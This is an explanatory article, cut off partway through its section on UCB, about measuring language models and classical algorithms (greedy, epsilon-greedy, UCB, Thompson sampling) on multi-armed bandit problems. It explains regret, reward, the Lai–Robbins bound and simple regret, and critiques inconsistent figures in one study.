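# Regret and Reward as Measures of Adaptive Agents: Comparisons with Greedy, UCB and Thompson Sampling Policies

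## The bandit problem and how a language model plays it

In a multi-armed bandit problem, or bandit problem, a person or program chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown and can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines must decide which one to play with each coin. Doctors face the same problem when they choose among several treatments for a disease with each new patient. An adaptive agent is any person or program that changes its choices based on the rewards from earlier ones. Researchers commonly score such an agent by its cumulative regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option, or by its time-averaged reward, the total it collects divided by the number of rounds. They then compare the score with those of three simple algorithms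 called greedy, upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling. Since about 2022, the agent tested has often been a large language model, a program trained to predict text.

### Arms, rounds and the gap

Most of these tests are based on the stochastic bandit problem, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines as follows. The agent has K options, called arms. Each arm i has its own probability distribution of rewards, with a mean μᵢ that the agent does not know. In every round the agent chooses one arm, and the environment draws a reward from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier rounds. The agent sees that reward but not the rewards the other arms would have given.

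The number of rounds is the horizon, T, and one complete play of all T rounds is a run. Because rewards are random, two runs of the same agent on the same arms can end very differently, so experimenters average over repeated runs. The highest mean among the arms is μ*, and the gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ. In other versions of the problem, an opponent sets the rewards or the means drift from round to round.

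The example throughout is the main test instance from *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). It has five arms, and each pays either 0 or 1. The best arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so every inferior arm has a gap of 0.2. The usual horizon is 100 rounds. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would collect 60 points on average, 16 more than the 44 expected from choosing at random.

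The bandit problem is difficult because the rewards are hidden. An agent learns about an arm only by choosing it, and it can choose only one arm per round. Exploration means choosing an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best so far. Exploring an arm that looks worse will usually earn less reward in that round if the arm is in fact worse.

On the standard instance, an agent that tries every arm ten times before settling on one uses 50 rounds, half the run, and earns 22 points on average, where the best arm alone would have earned 30. Ten draws of 0 or 1 give only a rough average, so in about 31% of runs at least one of the four inferior arms has a higher average than the best arm. In roughly another 20%, the best arm ties for the highest average with one or more of the others. An agent that commits at that point, breaking ties at random, settles on a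 wrong arm in about 42% of its runs. Further testing makes the choice more certain but uses more rounds on poor arms. How much testing is worthwhile depends on the horizon, because information gained with 1,000 rounds to go can bring in many times the reward given up to get it, while information gained in the last round is of no use.

The need for exploration also depends on the gap between the best arm's reward probability and the others'. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used an easier instance with four arms, where the best gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. After ten tries of each arm, an inferior arm leads in only about 1% of runs, and an agent can do well with hardly any deliberate exploration.

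### One round, with a language model as the agent

A language model reads and writes text, so an experimenter needs a program to connect it to the arms. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) describes this setup formally. One function converts the state of the task to text, the model maps that text to a reply, and a parsing function turns the reply into one of the K arms.

In the design that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, a program sends the model a prompt each round. The prompt first describes the task: a room has five buttons labelled blue, green, red, yellow and purple, each with a fixed but unknown mean reward, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible in a stated number of rounds. It then gives the history, which in the third round might be blue with reward 1 and green with reward 0, and asks the model to name the next button between a pair of answer tags.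 If the model answers "red", the program reads the colour from the tags and draws a reward, which is 1 with probability 0.6 if red is the best arm and 0.4 otherwise. The program adds the choice and reward to the history and sends the whole updated prompt for the fourth round. The run ends after T rounds.

The model is not retrained during a run, and in the simplest set-ups only text passes from one call to the next. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) ran five models on a simulated laboratory task with noisy measurements. Each model's only memory of earlier rounds was the history that the environment wrote into each prompt. Any learning therefore has to happen afresh in every call, as the model reads that history.

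Language models do not always reply with a valid choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave models a two-armed task framed as a space traveller choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. They cut each reply off after one token (a word or a piece of a word) and counted any reply other than X or Y as a round with zero reward. This rule keeps every run at full length, but a model loses reward for a badly formatted answer just as it would for a bad choice. They therefore reported the rate of invalid replies separately.

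### Raw and summarised history

The experimenter can write the record as a raw history, which lists every round in order, or as a summarised history, which gives the number of times the agent has chosen each arm and the arm's average reward. If the choices and rewards in the first six rounds were blue 1, green 0, red 1, blue 0, red 1, yellow 0, the summary would read: blue, two presses with average 0.50; green, one press with average 0.00; red, two presses with average 1.00; yellow, one press with average 0.00; purple, no presses.

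When each arm's mean is fixed and rewards are 0 or 1, a summary of counts and average rewards keeps everything the history reveals about the means, because the order of the rewards doesn't matter. UCB and greedy compute the same counts and averages before each choice. The summary spares the model this arithmetic, so a model that plays well with it may not play well without it. If the means drift, recent rewards should count for more than old ones, but a plain average doesn't show which are which. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out, with very many arms the agent may try each only a few times, so a table of averages is hardly shorter than the full history.

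Both forms remain in use. Austin and colleagues adapted the best-performing prompt of 2024, reducing the history to observed averages, and the prompt in *DORA Explorer* (2026) has the same five coloured buttons, counts and averages. Wang and colleagues listed every trial. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues listed past choices and rewards in JSON, a plain-text data format, before every decision.

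### Where the randomness comes from

Thompson sampling chooses partly at random, while greedy and UCB, apart from ties, do not. A language model can do either, depending on its temperature setting. The model scores every candidate for the next token, and temperature controls how closely the choice follows those scores. At 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply, and runs differ only because of random rewards and whatever the experimenter shuffles between runs. At 1 the program samples from the model's own probabilities, and higher temperatures make those probabilities more even. A second setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

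Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 to isolate deliberate exploration, and at temperature 1 to see whether outside randomness would help. It may not, because if the model puts 99% of its probability on "blue", sampling will produce "blue" almost every time, and the run will look much as it did at temperature 0. Experimenters also cannot always choose the temperature. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 was fixed at 1 by design.

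Another way to add randomness is to ask the model for a probability for each arm instead of a single arm. The model might answer with 60% for blue and 10% for each of the others, and the program then draws an arm from that distribution. This helps if a model can work out a sensible mixture but cannot sample from it faithfully, and it makes the intended randomness explicit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used this format only at temperature 0, so that the program's draw was the only source of randomness in the choice of arm.

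The prompts varied in five ways: the story (buttons or advertisements), the wording (neutral or with a hint about exploring), the history (raw or summarised), the answer (one arm or a distribution over arms), and whether the model answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought). Combining these options gave 32 prompts. Each of the 16 single-arm prompts ran at two temperatures, which brought the total for one model to 48 configurations, each scored as a separate agent.

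### Why so simple a task

Bandit problems are useful for testing language models because they largely isolate the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues list three abilities that a decision-making agent needs: generalising from examples, exploring, and planning for delayed consequences. In a bandit problem the agent's choices never alter the arms, so it has no delayed consequences to plan for. The experimenter also knows the best arm, which is seldom true of real decisions, and can compare the model with algorithms that have proven guarantees. Failure on this task suggests that a model will struggle with harder ones, but success is weaker evidence, because a remedy such as the summarised history may have no equivalent when the observations are complex.

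Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the bandit problem to the statistician William Thompson, who in 1933 wanted a way to allocate treatments in clinical trials, and to Herbert Robbins, who first formulated the stochastic version in 1952. Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds in 1985. Later work applied the algorithms to advertising, website design and the routing of data packets.

Zhang and colleagues recount that psychologists took up the same task to learn how people explore, more than to find the best way to do it. Daw and colleagues (2006) had volunteers play four arms whose means drifted over time, and Gershman (2018) used two arms with fixed means and runs of ten rounds. Such experiments led to a distinction between random exploration, where choices vary, and directed exploration, where a person seeks out the option they know least about. Psychiatrists have since reported less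 directed exploration in depression, and more random exploration in schizophrenia and attention-deficit disorder.

Language models entered bandit research through psychology. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 on classic experiments, including a bandit task. *CogBench* (2024) extended the approach to seven experiments and more than 35 models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, working from bandit theory, compared their models with algorithms, whereas the psychologists had compared theirs with people. The two approaches do not fit together perfectly, because a psychology experiment may run for only ten rounds, while the guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling are most meaningful over long horizons.

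Tests of this kind are a small part of the research that combines language models and bandits. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers. Most concern engineering, either using bandit algorithms to pick prompts or route queries to cheaper models, or using language models to supply a bandit algorithm with prior knowledge. The survey divides a bandit system into six parts: the objective, the definition of the arms, the environment, the form of the reward, the sampling strategy, and the rule that selects an arm. When a language model plays, it takes over the last two, and the experimenter sets the other four in text that the model reads.

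### What a test costs

Each round needs its own call to the model, so testing one configuration on one instance for 20 runs of 100 rounds takes 2,000 calls. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested 48 configurations of GPT-3.5 on two instances, or 192,000 calls. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much and was much slower, so they cut the main experiment to ten runs and ten representative prompts. With some longer runs added as a check, they still made about 50,000 calls. The models Wang and colleagues tested answered in a single token, so they could do 200 runs of 100 rounds, or 20,000 calls, for each of three models in each of eight conditions.

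An experiment needs enough runs to average out luck and enough rounds for a good agent to do measurably better than a bad one. Harder instances, with more arms or a smaller gap, need more of both.

Calls also become more expensive as a run goes on. With a raw history, the prompt for round 100 contains the 99 earlier rounds, and the prompts for the whole run contain 4,950 entries in total. The prompts for a run of 500 rounds contain 124,750, about 25 times as many for five times the rounds. Models that reason at length before answering cost even more. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that the open model gpt-oss-20b, at its high reasoning setting, used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each sampling decision in an evidence-gathering task related to the bandit. At 10,000 tokens a round, twenty runs of 100 rounds would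 use 20 million tokens for a single configuration.

The simple algorithms take very little compute to run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran each one 1,000 times on every instance, and most language model configurations 10 or 20 times. Austin and colleagues ran UCB 10,000 times per condition and each language model ten times.

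## Calculating regret and time-averaged reward

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish three versions of regret, which differ in how they treat luck. Write Aₜ for the arm the agent chooses in round t, and X(i, t) for the reward that arm i would pay in round t. The realised regret of one run is

maxᵢ Σₜ X(i, t) − Σₜ X(Aₜ, t)

Realised regret is the total reward from whichever arm would have given the most over the whole run, minus the agent's own total. If that arm would have given 57 points and the agent earned 52, the realised regret is 5. An experimenter can calculate it only in a simulation that also draws rewards for the arms the agent did not choose. It can be negative, because an agent that switches between arms may happen to choose several of them in the rounds when they give high rewards, and so earn more than any single arm would have given.

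Expected regret is the average of the realised regret over all possible runs. Pseudo-regret leaves the rewards out and uses the true means of the chosen arms:

T μ* − E[Σₜ μ(Aₜ)]

where E is the average over all possible runs and μ(Aₜ) is the mean of arm Aₜ. All three versions compare the agent with one fixed arm, so they do not suit tasks where the best arm changes during the run.

Expected regret is never smaller than pseudo-regret, and it can be much larger when the arms are nearly equal. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the case where every arm has a mean of 0.5. With five such arms and 100 rounds, the pseudo-regret is 0 because no arm is worse than another. But the highest total among the five arms would be about 56 points on average, while the agent can expect only 50, so its expected regret is about 6 whichever arms it chooses. These random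 fluctuations grow like the square root of T, so no policy can guarantee an expected regret that grows more slowly, whereas pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. On the standard instance, the two differ by less than 0.1 point because the best arm leads by 20 points on average and nearly always has the highest total.

Bandit theorists mostly work with pseudo-regret, which Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) call expected regret in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. The plain terms "regret" and "cumulative regret" usually mean pseudo-regret too.

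Calculating regret from the means also removes much of the noise from a test. An agent that chooses the best arm in all 100 rounds has a regret of exactly 0 in every run, but its total reward has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so a total of 55 or 65 is not unusual. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds were too few to separate successful from unsuccessful methods by accumulated reward. Regret calculated from the means still varies between runs, because the agent sees different rewards and makes different choices, but randomness in the rewards no longer adds noise directly to the score.

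### Gap times number of choices

Once the agent has chosen an arm, the reward it can expect in that round is the arm's mean. Its expected loss in the round is therefore μ* − μ(Aₜ), which is the gap of the chosen arm. Adding up the losses arm by arm instead of round by round gives

regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ]

where Nᵢ is the number of rounds in which the agent chose arm i. The best arm has a gap of 0 and contributes nothing.

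In the standard instance, where the gap is 0.2, the regret is 0.2 times the number of rounds spent on inferior arms. An agent that chooses at random spends 80 of its 100 rounds on them and has a regret of 16. An agent that chooses the best arm in 70 rounds has a regret of 0.2 × 30 = 6. An agent that never chooses the best arm has the maximum regret of 20.

Regret does not depend on when the mistakes happened. One agent might try inferior arms for 30 rounds and then choose the best arm for the remaining 70. Another might choose the best arm for 70 rounds, then abandon it after a run of bad luck and never return, which is called a suffix failure. Both have a regret of 6, although only the first would do well in a longer run. A plot of regret against rounds shows the difference, since the first agent's curve goes flat while the second's is still climbing when the run ends.

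### Average reward, rescaled reward and best-arm frequency

The expected time-averaged reward is the best arm's mean minus the regret per round:

average reward = μ* − regret / T

Random play on the standard instance therefore averages 0.6 − 16/100 = 0.44, and choosing the best arm 70 times gives 0.6 − 6/100 = 0.54. The expected average can only range from 0.40 to 0.60. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale the average reward by subtracting 0.4 and dividing by 0.2, and they report the median over runs. The expected value of the rescaled reward lies between 0 and 1, but individual runs can fall outside that range. For example, a lucky run with 65 points has a rescaled reward of 1.25.

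Austin and colleagues report normalised regret, which is the regret divided by the largest regret possible on the instance. Best-arm frequency is the share of rounds in which the agent chose the best arm. On the standard instance all of these scores carry the same information:

| Play over 100 rounds | Regret | Average reward | Rescaled reward | Normalised regret | Best-arm frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
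| Best arm every round | 0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Best arm in 70 rounds | 6 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Random choice | 16 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Best arm never | 20 | 0.40 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

Normalised regret and best-arm frequency agree here only because the four inferior arms are equally bad. Austin and colleagues used three arms with means of 75, 50 and 25. An agent that always chooses the middle arm loses 25 points a round out of a possible 50, so its normalised regret is 0.5 and its best-arm frequency is 0%. An agent that splits its rounds evenly between the best and worst arms has the same normalised regret but a best-arm frequency of 50%.

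Normalised regret is also hard to compare across instances, because random choice scores 0.8 on the standard instance and 0.5 on Austin and colleagues' three arms. A score of 0.5 is therefore much better than chance on the standard instance but no better than chance on the three arms. Readers need the random-choice score for the same instance beside each result.

The same scaling can serve as a training signal. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on bandit problems and tried rewarding each choice with 1 − Δ/Δₘₐₓ, where Δ is the gap of the chosen arm and Δₘₐₓ is the largest gap. The best arm always earns 1 and the worst 0, regardless of the payout drawn. Averaged over a run, this signal equals 1 minus the normalised regret. They found it made training more efficient on tasks with very noisy rewards.

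### Linear, square-root and logarithmic growth

Theorists judge a policy mainly by how its regret grows with the horizon. Regret grows linearly if the agent keeps making mistakes at a constant rate. Random choice on the standard instance loses 0.16 a round, so its regret is 16 after 100 rounds and 160 after 1,000. The agent that tries each arm ten times and then commits to the one with the highest average reward also has linear regret. It loses 8 points during the trial, then an average of 0.084 a round because it commits to a wrong arm in about 42% of runs. Its regret is about 12 after 100 rounds and 88 after 1,000.

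When regret grows logarithmically, multiplying the horizon by ten always adds the same amount of regret, and the regret per round falls towards zero. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran UCB on the standard instance, its median rescaled reward was 0.55 at 100 rounds and 0.70 at 200. If the median is used in place of the mean, these scores correspond to regrets of about 9 and 12, so doubling the number of rounds increased regret by only about a third.

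Square-root growth lies in between, and a horizon 100 times as long brings ten times the regret. It appears when we choose the worst instance for the policy at each horizon instead of keeping one instance fixed. If the gap is tiny, each mistake adds little regret, and if it is large, the agent soon notices its mistakes. The worst gap is roughly √(K/T), which gives regret of order √(KT). With five arms and 100 rounds, √(K/T) is 0.22, so the standard instance, with its gap of 0.2, is close to the hardest for a test of this length.

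Growth rates rank policies reliably only over long horizons. Epsilon-greedy chooses a random arm in a fixed share of rounds, often 10%, and in the other rounds the arm with the highest average reward so far. Its regret grows linearly because the random choices never stop. On the standard instance, however, they add only 0.016 to regret per round, so their total of 0.016T stays below a logarithmic regret of 9.9 ln T until about round 5,300.

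Individual runs can also go very badly even when average regret grows slowly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the regret of UCB usually stays close to its logarithmic average, but that it has a small probability of being proportional to T, which falls only as a power of T.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best any reliable policy can achieve on a fixed instance. Their result applies to consistent policies, those that choose every inferior arm less and less often as a share of the run, on every instance, with the number of such choices growing more slowly than any power of T. The condition rules out a policy such as "always choose blue", which has no regret when blue happens to be the best arm and linear regret otherwise. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the bound as

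lim inf (regret / ln T) ≥ Σᵢ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*) as T → ∞

with the sum running over the inferior arms. The lim inf is the lowest level to which the ratio keeps returning as T grows, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two probabilities apart:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose red has a mean of 0.4. The proof compares this instance with an altered one that is identical except that red's mean is slightly above 0.6. A consistent policy must choose red nearly all the time on the altered instance, and it can only tell the two instances apart by choosing red. Each reward from red supplies, on average, kl(0.4, 0.6) units of evidence against the altered instance. A policy that abandons red with too little evidence will sometimes do so when red is the best arm, which causes large regret over T rounds. To make this mistake rare enough,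 the policy needs about ln T units of evidence, and so about ln T / kl(0.4, 0.6) choices of red.

For the standard instance, kl(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), which is about 0.081. Each of the four inferior arms contributes 0.2/0.081, or about 2.47, for a total of about 9.9. According to the bound, regret should eventually grow at least as fast as 9.9 ln T.

At T = 100 this expression is about 45, but regret over 100 rounds cannot exceed 20. The formula drops below the maximum regret only after about 280 rounds. It describes a limit as T goes to infinity, so it does not apply to a 100-round test. An agent with a regret of 9 has therefore not beaten the bound, and the difference between 9 and 45 does not measure the agent's quality.

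Published guarantees for good policies are just as uninformative over 100 rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the regret of UCB, for rewards between 0 and 1, is at most the sum over inferior arms of (2α/Δᵢ) ln T + α/(α − 2), where α is a setting greater than 2. With α = 3, this bound is about 565 points at T = 100 on the standard instance, and it falls below the trivial maximum of 0.2T only after about 5,200 rounds. A lower bound that holds at every horizon, which Garivier and colleagues quote from earlier work, is too small to be informative. It guarantees that every policy has a regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some instance, which is only about 1.1 points for five arms and 100 rounds.

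Garivier and colleagues describe three phases in the growth of regret. At first the agent cannot tell the arms apart and chooses them about equally often, so regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences become visible, and only then does regret grow logarithmically. They simulated Thompson sampling on six arms that gave a reward between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Regret was linear at first and remained below the Lai–Robbins curve unless the horizon was extremely long. One reason is that the exact lower bound contains a negative correction of order ln ln T, which matters at any horizon an experimenter can reach.

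They expect the linear phase to last on the order of K/kl rounds, or about 62 on the standard instance. This is a rough guide, because the theorem they prove with the same dependence on K covers only K/(32 kl) rounds, fewer than two here. Still, a 100-round test probably falls mostly within the linear and transition phases, where even an excellent policy spends many rounds on inferior arms.

The same difficulty arises beyond bandits. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that early analyses, which let the amount of data go to infinity with everything else fixed, offer limited guidance on how much data an algorithm needs in modern applications. For a short bandit test, the practical alternative is to run the reference policies on the same instance for the same number of rounds as the agent.

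### One instance or many

The figures above are for a single instance. Experimenters can also draw a new instance for each run and average the regret over the draws. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen and colleagues trained models on instances drawn from a distribution, then tested them on that distribution and on others. In one training distribution, for example, each instance had five 0/1 arms whose means were each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

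Average regret over random instances can hide large differences in difficulty. When the means of five arms are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the best arm has a mean of 0.83 on average, and random choice has a regret of about 33 over 100 rounds, twice its regret on the standard instance. In about 23% of draws, the best two arms are less than 0.05 apart, so an agent that settles on the second-best arm loses under 5 points a run. In another 33%, the gap is above 0.2 and the best arm is easier to identify. An agent can therefore have low average regret on such a distribution while often missing the best arm, and that average does not show how the agent would do on the standard instance.

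Bayes regret is the average regret over a distribution of bandit instances. *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes it from two other measures, the regret on one instance and the worst-case regret over all instances. Worst-case regret is a more cautious target because it gives unlikely instances as much weight as common ones. *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization* (2019) argues that Bayes regret is a good objective when the distribution can be estimated from past data, which is increasingly possible.

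A policy that knows the distribution of bandit problems has an advantage. In the setting of *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023), the agent receives this distribution in advance. A language model trained on thousands of draws from such a distribution can learn some of the same information, such as how high a good arm's mean usually is. Plain UCB does not have this information. When a trained model has lower average regret than UCB on its training distribution, part of the difference may come from this information rather than from better exploration.

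### Simple regret

Cumulative regret adds up the regret from every round, but in some tasks only the final decision matters. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every round matters because each patient who receives the worse treatment is harmed. A company testing formulas for a skin cream cares mainly about the one it ends up selling. For the second kind of task, the paper uses simple regret, the gap between the mean reward of the best arm and that of the arm the agent recommends after its last round.

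On the standard instance, cumulative regret and simple regret can rank the same agents differently. An agent that tries each arm 20 times over 100 rounds has a cumulative regret of 16, the same as random choice. It then recommends the arm with the highest average and is wrong in about 26% of runs, so its simple regret is about 0.053 (the gap of 0.2 times the error rate). An agent that tries each arm ten times and spends the other 50 rounds on the leader has a lower cumulative regret, about 12. If it recommends that same arm at the end, it is wrong in 42% of runs, and its simple regret is higher, about 0.084.

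Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which the smaller the cumulative regret a policy guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be on some instances. A policy with logarithmic cumulative regret chooses inferior arms so rarely that it gathers evidence about them slowly. Its simple regret can therefore shrink no faster than a power of the number of rounds, while sampling all the arms equally makes simple regret shrink exponentially. This result applies to long runs, and their analysis and simulations also show that policies designed for low cumulative regret can make better final recommendations than equal sampling over a small or moderate number of rounds.

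Many real tasks fall between the cumulative-regret and simple-regret problems. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) considers an agent that has some free rounds before its regret starts to count, like a robot calibrated in a laboratory before it works in a warehouse. With no free rounds, this is the cumulative-regret problem, and if only the last round counts, it is the simple-regret problem. If the number of free rounds grows faster than ln T, the agent can search systematically, commit to the arm that performed best and keep its later regret below a constant. An agent that looks wasteful in a test where every round counts might therefore be the better choice for a job with a trial period.

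### A table in which the scores disagree

Reward and best-arm frequency calculated from the same runs on a two-armed instance must rank agents in the same order, apart from chance. The main results in *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) break this rule. The study tested four small open language models, which learned the outcome of each choice only from sentences such as "you earned a token". The paper describes a two-armed task in which the arms give a token with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.30, and 500 runs of 25 rounds, or 12,500 rounds per agent. The last column below shows each reported best-arm rate multiplied by 12,500.

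| Agent | Reported cumulative reward | Reported best-arm rate | Rate × 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8,297 | 51.1% | 6,388 |
| UCB | 4,696 | 47.6% | 5,950 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 6,029 | 38.1% | 4,763 |
| Random choice | 5,783 | 31.8% | 3,975 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11,150 | 89.2% | 11,150 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,686 | 37.5% | 4,688 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,946 | 31.6% | 3,950 |
| Phi-2 | 3,181 | 25.4% | 3,175 |

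UCB has a higher best-arm rate than epsilon-greedy but a much lower reward. On the two-armed task, the better arm yields 0.35 more tokens per choice on average, so the expected totals at these rates are about 5,830 tokens for UCB and 5,420 for epsilon-greedy. Chance cannot explain UCB's lower reward, because the standard deviation of a total over 12,500 rounds is only about 56 tokens.

The random baseline chose the best arm 31.8% of the time, whereas random choice between two arms would pick the better one half the time. The benchmark also includes tasks with three, four and five arms, and the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 is 32.1%, so the baselines' rates almost certainly pool all four tasks. Pooling could also explain the reversal, since in tasks with several inferior arms an agent can choose both the best arm and the worst arm more often. Lim and colleagues do not state what they pooled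 for the rates or the rewards, so this cannot be confirmed from the table. But Thompson sampling's 8,297 tokens did not come from 12,500 rounds of the two-armed task, where even perfect play earns about 8,125.

The models' figures have a different problem. Each "reward" equals the best-arm rate times 12,500, apart from rounding, so the column counts choices of the better arm rather than tokens earned. At its reported rate, Qwen3-4B would have earned about 7,650 tokens. According to the paper's appendix, the models' rates also come only from the two-armed task, where random choice would score 50%. Three of the four models score below that.

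Lim and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B, at 89.2%, significantly outperformed the classical methods. However, that rate is for two arms, while the baselines apparently cover two to five. In the appendix, Qwen3-4B averages 44.56% over all the tests, below UCB's 47.6% and Thompson sampling's 51.1%. With five arms, it chose the best one in 6.53% of rounds, compared with 20% for random choice.

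## How greedy, upper-confidence-bound and Thompson sampling policies choose

Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling differ only in how they score the arms. Before each round, each policy computes a score for every arm from that arm's past rewards, then chooses the arm with the highest score.

Suppose an agent has played eight rounds with three arms, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The red arm gave 1 in three of its five rounds, the blue arm gave 1 in one of its two, and the green arm gave 0 in its only round. The average rewards are 0.6 for red, 0.5 for blue and 0 for green, and the agent must now choose an arm for round nine.

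### Greedy

Greedy tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the highest average, breaking ties at random. In the example it chooses red. It would switch to blue if red gave a reward of 0 in each of the next two rounds, because red's average would then fall to 3/7, or 0.43, which is below blue's. It will never choose green again, because green's average will stay at 0 unless the agent chooses it, and the averages of red and blue will always be above 0 since each has given a reward of 1 at least once.

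Greedy can abandon the best arm in the same way. On the standard instance, it begins by trying each of the five arms once. The best arm pays 0 on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four pays 1 with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. Both happen with probability

0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35

After that, greedy never returns to the best arm, however long the run.

Greedy can also fail when all five arms return 0 at first. It then chooses among them at random until one returns 1, and 73% of the time that arm is an inferior one. This raises the total chance of failure to about 39%. The best arm can also return 1 on its first try and then fall behind after a few zeros. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each and found that in 48% of them, greedy never chose the best arm in the second half.

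Greedy's average regret grows linearly because a fixed share of runs gets stuck on an inferior arm. The runs that fail at the very start, 35% of the total, add 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 points of regret per round on their own. In the *DORA Explorer* simulations, greedy's average regret was 20.3 points after 200 rounds and 48.5 after 500. That is an increase of 0.094 points per round, as expected if about 47% of runs were stuck.

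When two arms have similar mean rewards, the greedy policy's chance of settling on the worse one falls only slowly as the number of initial trials grows. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied a stream of customers who each read all earlier reviews and buy the product that looks best. Because no customer explores, together they behave like the greedy policy. Suppose they start with N₀ reviews of each of two products. They can fail to choose the better product if all N₀ of its reviews are bad, but this becomes very rare as N₀ grows. With ten reviews and a mean of 0.6, it happens about once in 10,000 cases. They can also fail if the better product merely has a below-average start and the worse product's average never drops low enough to lose the lead. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the gap between the means is small, below roughly 1/√N₀,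 the chance of this is at least a constant times 1/√N₀, which falls far more slowly than the chance of all the reviews being bad. They extend the result to more than two arms.

A greedy agent, which always chooses the arm with the higher current expectation, can fail to explore even when its prior beliefs are accurate. Suppose it initially expects a mean reward of 0.6 from the red arm and 0.5 from the blue arm, and the true means are drawn from its prior distribution. Banihashem and colleagues show that the probability that it never tries blue is at least 0.1, the difference between the two expectations. Blue is the better arm in some of the runs where the agent never tries it.

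Theorists had long believed that greedy performs poorly but had proved it only for special cases. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of bandit problems with any known structure, which found that greedy typically has a positive chance of failure. Greedy does well in some other problems, such as those with a very large number of nearly optimal arms.

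### Epsilon-greedy

The simplest fix is epsilon-greedy, which chooses an arm at random in a share ε of the rounds. With ε = 0.1 in the three-arm example, it chooses red with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or 93%, and blue and green with probability 3.3% each. It never stops trying any arm, but its regret still grows linearly if ε stays constant.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, show that epsilon-greedy achieves logarithmic regret if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. Their rule is

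ε = min(1, cK / (d² t))

where K is the number of arms, c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the smallest gap. The policy therefore needs to know something about the gap in advance. For a good guarantee, Auer and colleagues suggest a c above 5. On the standard instance, with c = 5 and d = 0.2, the formula gives ε = 1 for the first 625 rounds. In a 100-round test, the version of epsilon-greedy with the guarantee would choose every arm at random.

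Epsilon-greedy's performance depends heavily on how fast ε shrinks. In *DORA Explorer*, the policy starts at ε = 0.1 and multiplies ε by 0.99 after every round. It therefore makes about ten random choices on average, however long the run lasts, and about two of them land on the best arm. In roughly 13% of runs, none do. Under the 1/t rule, the expected number of random choices keeps growing without limit. This explains why the epsilon-greedy policy in *DORA Explorer* has higher regret than greedy at 200 rounds (22.4 against 20.3) and only slightly lower regret at 500 (45.0 against 48.5). It is a weak version of epsilon-greedy to compare language models against.

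### Upper confidence bounds

UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus shrinks as the agent chooses the arm more often. An arm can have a high score because it has paid well or because the agent knows little about it. A common form of the score is

average + √(C / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has chosen the arm and C is a constant. With C = 1, the scores in the example are 1.05 for red, 1.21 for blue and 1.00 for green, so the policy chooses blue.

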